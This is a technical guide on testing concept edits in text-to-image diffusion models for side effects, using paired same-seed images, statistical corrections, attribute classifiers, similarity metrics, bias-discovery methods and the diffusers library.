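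The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The p-value for glasses rises to 20 × 0.0075 = 0.15, which is no longer convincing. With this correction, even a change that always goes in the same direction needs at least ten pairs to be significant.

But a result that isn't significant after correction isn't evidence of no effect. Wei and colleagues compared an attractiveness classifier's error rates for 15 pairs of racial groups. The rate was 25 per cent for Indian faces and 10 per cent for Black faces, with a corrected p-value of 0.13. The uncorrected value was about 0.009, almost the same as for the glasses. A gap of 15 percentage points would matter if it were real, so it makes sense to collect more data.

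An image generator can easily produce more data, so the first 200 pairs can be used to search for concepts that may have changed. If only glasses look suspicious, one can generate 200 new pairs and test glasses alone, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If several concepts look suspicious, the correction only has to cover those.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative for the first search. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, not the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 · k/20. If glasses had the fourth-smallest p-value, its threshold would be 0.01 and glasses would stay on the list.

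### Strength, prompts and random shifts

A single strength can give a misleading picture of an edit. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, edit group scenes by giving each person a separate target gender and race. For each person, their method predicts the velocity with a prompt embedding shifted towards that target, subtracts the ordinary prediction, and adds the difference only inside the person's outline. They tried five strengths on FLUX.1-dev:

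| Strength of the embedding shift | Race as intended | Gender as intended | Change in similarity to the prompt (CLIP) | Background preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 72.2% | −0.026 | 0.916 |
| 2.0 | 70.8% | 75.7% | −0.033 | 0.900 |
| 2.5 | 72.3% | 74.0% | −0.042 | 0.890 |
| 3.0 | 63.6% | 73.8% | −0.052 | 0.876 |
| 3.5 | 43.8% | 56.6% | −0.104 | 0.842 |

Raising the edit strength above 2.5 made the edit hit its targets less often and damage more of the picture. Two methods should therefore be compared at strengths that give the same success rate for the target, since the same setting can have different effects in each. Varying the strength also helps in judging a suspected side effect. If the edit causes people to lose their glasses, the glasses should usually disappear more often as strength increases, at least until the images start to break down.

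The starting step matters in a similar way. When the edit ended at step 10 of 21, starting it at step 2, 4 or 6 gave the intended gender for 78, 76 and 65 per cent of people, respectively, while background preservation rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and then 0.96.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also say that their edits preserve signs of occupation, such as nurses' scrubs and construction workers' helmets. Their pictures support this, but the background score can't confirm it, because scrubs and helmets are inside the people's outlines. Labelling helmets before and after the edit would test this directly.

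Testing new prompts can reveal problems that don't show up in an average. Across 30 occupations, the same method improved racial balance in all except one, but gender balance got worse in five. For cleaners, the deviation from equal shares rose from 0.36 to 0.52. With 150 images per occupation, chance could explain some of these results, as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest. Each prompt should have its own seeds, since images from the same starting noise often share a layout and so aren't independent evidence.

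The random shift shows how often labels change when the disturbance has no intended meaning. It is better to keep one random pattern throughout and rescale it at each step to the length of the edit's shift, because much of the noise would cancel out if it were redrawn at every step, making the control too weak. If the edit uses a mask or threshold, the random shift should affect the same number of elements.

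Every seed now has an unedited image, an edited one and a randomly shifted one. Suppose the random shift removes glasses from four people and adds them to four others. Glasses are then somewhat unstable in this model, but that doesn't explain why the edit removed them from 15 people and added them to only three. McNemar's test can compare the edited and randomly shifted images directly. Shifts of equal size can change the image by different amounts, so it helps to report how much each one changed it overall.

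### How often attribute classifiers are wrong

An attribute classifier assigns labels such as "female" or "aged 20 to 29" to a face. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested three such classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. The prompts named the group, for example "a group of three Black women", so the intended label was known. CLIP works as a classifier here by matching each face with written labels.

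| Classifier | Race correct | No usable answer for race | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for edited images. A model given the prompt "Black women" tends to draw faces that clearly fit the description, while a moderate edit can leave a face ambiguous. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also discarded images in which a detector found the wrong number of faces. The three classifiers agreed closely, but they could still make the same mistakes on ambiguous faces.

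Wei and colleagues measured FairFace's accuracy on photographs at 97 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for race. For age, its accuracy was 86 per cent on one set of photographs and averaged 73 per cent over three sets. Most age errors confused neighbouring age groups, so FairFace could miss an edit that makes people look ten years younger.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In *FairFace* (2019), the classifier's original paper, gender accuracy averaged over three test sets ranged from 83 to 98.5 per cent across subgroups, and race accuracy from 25 to 93 per cent. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes that earlier audits found commercial gender classifiers least accurate for dark-skinned women.

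Facial expressions can also affect how a classifier labels race. When Wei and colleagues generated faces with prompts that specified race and emotion, FairFace recognised 80 per cent of the White faces as White when the prompt said "disgusted", but only 70 per cent when it said "happy". An edit that also made people smile could therefore appear to reduce the number of White people.

Random labelling errors usually make side effects harder to detect. If a labeller were wrong about 2 per cent of images in the glasses example, we would expect about 18 losses and 6 gains instead of 15 and 3, and the p-value would triple to about 0.023.

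Classifier errors that depend on gender are more serious because they can make an edit appear to have a side effect it doesn't have. Wei and colleagues' attractiveness classifier was wrong for 23 per cent of photographs of women and 9 per cent of photographs of men. Among people human raters had placed in the middle category, it put 13.6 per cent of the women and 8.9 per cent of the men in the lowest. If an edit turned 1,000 men in the middle category into 1,000 women in the same category, the number the classifier rated low would rise from about 89 to about 136.

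Wei and colleagues argue that a classifier's bias cancels out when one compares each prompt with a neutral baseline, unless the bias depends on the prompt. With a gender edit, the bias often does depend on the prompt, because the edit changes the kind of face the classifier has to label. A person should therefore check every pair in which a label changed and a sample of the rest. In the glasses example, that means checking only 18 pairs plus the sample.

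Sometimes the software finds no face. For "fearful" prompts, this happened in 20.7 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 29.1 per cent from another model, Wan2.1, often because people had their hands over their faces. Wei and colleagues replaced these images, which is reasonable for counting groups but breaks up pairs of images made from the same seed. Dropping those pairs instead could hide the change being tested, so "no face found" should be a separate label.

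### What similarity scores miss

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network. Like CLIP similarity, it gives a single number that doesn't identify what changed. He and colleagues illustrate this with five methods for adding a smile. Their table also includes an identity score, which uses a face-recognition network to compare the person before and after the edit, and the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), which compares the change in the target attribute with the average change in other attributes. Lower is better for LPIPS, and higher is better for the other scores.

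| Method | CLIP similarity to the text | LPIPS | Identity | EPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.166 | 0.251 | 0.564 | 1.23 |
| SwiftEdit | 0.171 | 0.251 | 0.358 | 3.36 |
| Asyrp | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.238 | 3.20 |
| CASL | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.566 | 4.47 |
| MasaCtrl | 0.204 | 0.678 | 0.193 | 1.69 |

Asyrp and CASL have the same CLIP score, but Asyrp changed the person's identity far more. Boundary and SwiftEdit have the same LPIPS, but their EPRs differ by a factor of almost three. MasaCtrl has the best CLIP score and the worst LPIPS and identity scores. The EPR is unreliable because it depends on the choice of classifier, but the other scores are enough to show that a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

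Imperfect reconstruction also raises LPIPS. Passing a photograph through the model without an edit gave an LPIPS of 0.169, so reconstruction error may account for much of CASL's 0.243. This matters less for generated pairs, because a deterministic sampler reproduces the original image when there is no edit.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images without matching each edited image to its original. If an edit removed glasses from 15 people and gave similar glasses to 15 others, the FID might barely change. It can also improve because of a side effect, as it did when *SEGA*'s edits removed flaws from generated faces. The FID is useful for detecting a general loss of realism or variety, but not for testing whether a particular concept changed.

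### Vision-language models and human raters

A vision-language model can answer questions that no standard classifier covers, such as whether a person is wearing a helmet. Each prompt should include only one image, leave out the edit's name, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. A question like "Did the edit make her younger?" suggests the expected answer and reveals which image was edited.

These models have no general error rate, because their accuracy varies with the concept, the wording and the kind of picture. The models in Sammani and colleagues' study agreed on animals, but this is weak evidence about age or ethnicity, and models that agree can share a bias. The best approach is to compare a model's answers with human labels on the images under test. If it agrees with people on 95 of 100 images, its true agreement rate is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. The comparison should cover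 men and women separately, for the same reason as with classifiers.

Human labels aren't always reliable either. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to identify the race of 300 generated faces. Their answers matched the prompt's label for 96 per cent of Asian faces, 97 per cent of Black faces and 89 per cent of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and they were almost equally likely to call Latino faces "Latino" or "Middle Eastern". The raters may have misjudged these faces, or the generators may have drawn some of them badly. Either way, a reported change from Latino to Middle Eastern would be weak evidence of a real change.

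Human raters are also expensive, since having three people label 20 concepts in both images of 200 pairs requires 24,000 answers. A more practical approach is to have a model label everything and have people check the pairs whose labels differ between the two images, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Finding changes that are not on the list

All these tests depend on the list of concepts they check. *FairT2I* (2025) argues that no fixed list can suit every possible prompt, and that people may overlook biases when they write one. It uses a language model to propose the attributes instead.

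OpenBias, a widely used method of this kind, also checks the proposed biases. As *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it, a language model reads a caption and suggests possible biases, each with a question and a set of answers. The image generator then makes several pictures for the caption, and a visual question-answering model answers the questions for each picture. More lopsided answers indicate a stronger bias.

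*TIBET* (2023) also starts with suggestions from a language model, but turns each one into alternative prompts. For "a doctor", these could be "a female doctor" and "an old doctor". Comparing the images from the original prompt with those from the alternatives shows which version the image model draws by default.

To adapt these methods to an edit, one can give the language model the prompt and the edit's label and ask what else might change. A vision-language model then answers the resulting questions for both images in each pair, and McNemar's test checks whether the answers to each yes/no question changed significantly more often in one direction than the other. The main weakness is that a model that reads only text will tend to suggest familiar stereotypes. For "woman" it would probably suggest youth, long hair and make-up, but it might miss the "side pose" feature that Shi and colleagues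 found inside the network.

*AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to look for biases in images without a fixed set of categories. In its own comparison with OpenBias, it detected up to 98.7 per cent of general biases. That figure probably overstates how well it would find subtle side effects, because human annotators had kept only images that clearly contained the target biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified each detection as correct or incorrect, so any errors it made also affect the figure.

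*MineTheGap* (2025) searches for prompts that expose a bias. A language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, which is scored by comparing 15 generated images with 15 written variations of the same scene. A prompt scores as biased when the images leave out possibilities that the written variations include. The search found, for example, that FLUX.1 schnell always drew a playing dog on grass and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up, two tendencies nobody had listed beforehand. This kind of search could supply the new prompts for testing an edit in step 7.

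One can test a discovery method by planting a side effect. For example, one could add "glasses" to the prompt "woman" and see whether the method reports glasses. Repeating this with ten concepts would give a rough detection rate, though planted changes may be more obvious than real ones. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) did something similar by comparing ordinary models with deliberately biased ones.

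Any change found this way needs to be confirmed on images from new seeds, because even a chance pattern would seem real if tested on the same images.

### Software

The most convenient starting point is diffusers, Hugging Face's Python library for diffusion models. Its *Semantic Guidance* page documents the class SemanticStableDiffusionPipeline, which applies *SEGA*'s edits in Stable Diffusion. By default, the class uses an edit scale of 5, a warm-up of 10 steps and a threshold of 0.9, which keeps the largest 10 per cent of the edit's elements.

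Three settings are particularly useful for testing:

- "generator" controls the random numbers. Creating a new generator with the same seed for each run produces a same-seed pair.
- "reverse_editing_direction" removes a concept instead of adding it.
- "sem_guidance" accepts ready-made guidance vectors, one for each step, which makes it possible to apply the random shift.

The pipeline also returns a list of the images that its safety checker flagged. These images also need a separate label, because excluding them would distort the results if edits towards "woman" trigger the checker more often.

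Developers still update the diffusers library but no longer maintain this pipeline. PyPI, Python's package index, lists diffusers 0.43.0 with a signature from November 2026. An unofficial copy of the *Semantic Guidance* page has a notice that the pipeline still works but that the developers no longer test it or accept changes to it. According to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.41.0 removed some deprecated code and version 0.42.0 requires Python 3.11 or later. Anyone who depends on the pipeline should therefore use a separate environment with a version that supports it, and record the version number. Version 0.42.1 fixed a security problem in loading models, so anyone using an older version should load model files only from trusted sources.

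| Task | Software |
|---|---|
| Editing with extra prompts | The semantic pipeline in diffusers |
| Editing several people separately | Code and trained weights from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Difference maps | The DiffEdit pipeline in diffusers |
| Attention maps | The daam Python package |
| Information maps | Code published by Kong and colleagues |
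| Sparse features | The DiffLens code published by Shi and colleagues |
| Labelling faces | FairFace or DeepFace |
| Perceptual distance | The lpips Python package |
| General bias scores | Try Before You Bias, from Vice and colleagues |
| Paired tests and corrections | The mcnemar and multipletests functions in statsmodels |

Try Before You Bias is an open-source tool with a web application. It measures how unevenly objects appear in the images, how often requested objects are missing or unrequested ones appear, and how often the images fail to match the prompt. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used it to compare publicly available models. The tool's scores describe whole sets of images, so testing an edit still requires labels for each same-seed pair.

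Research code often works only with the library versions its creators used. Reproducing a published example before trying a new edit is worthwhile, because an incompatible version can change the results without an error message.
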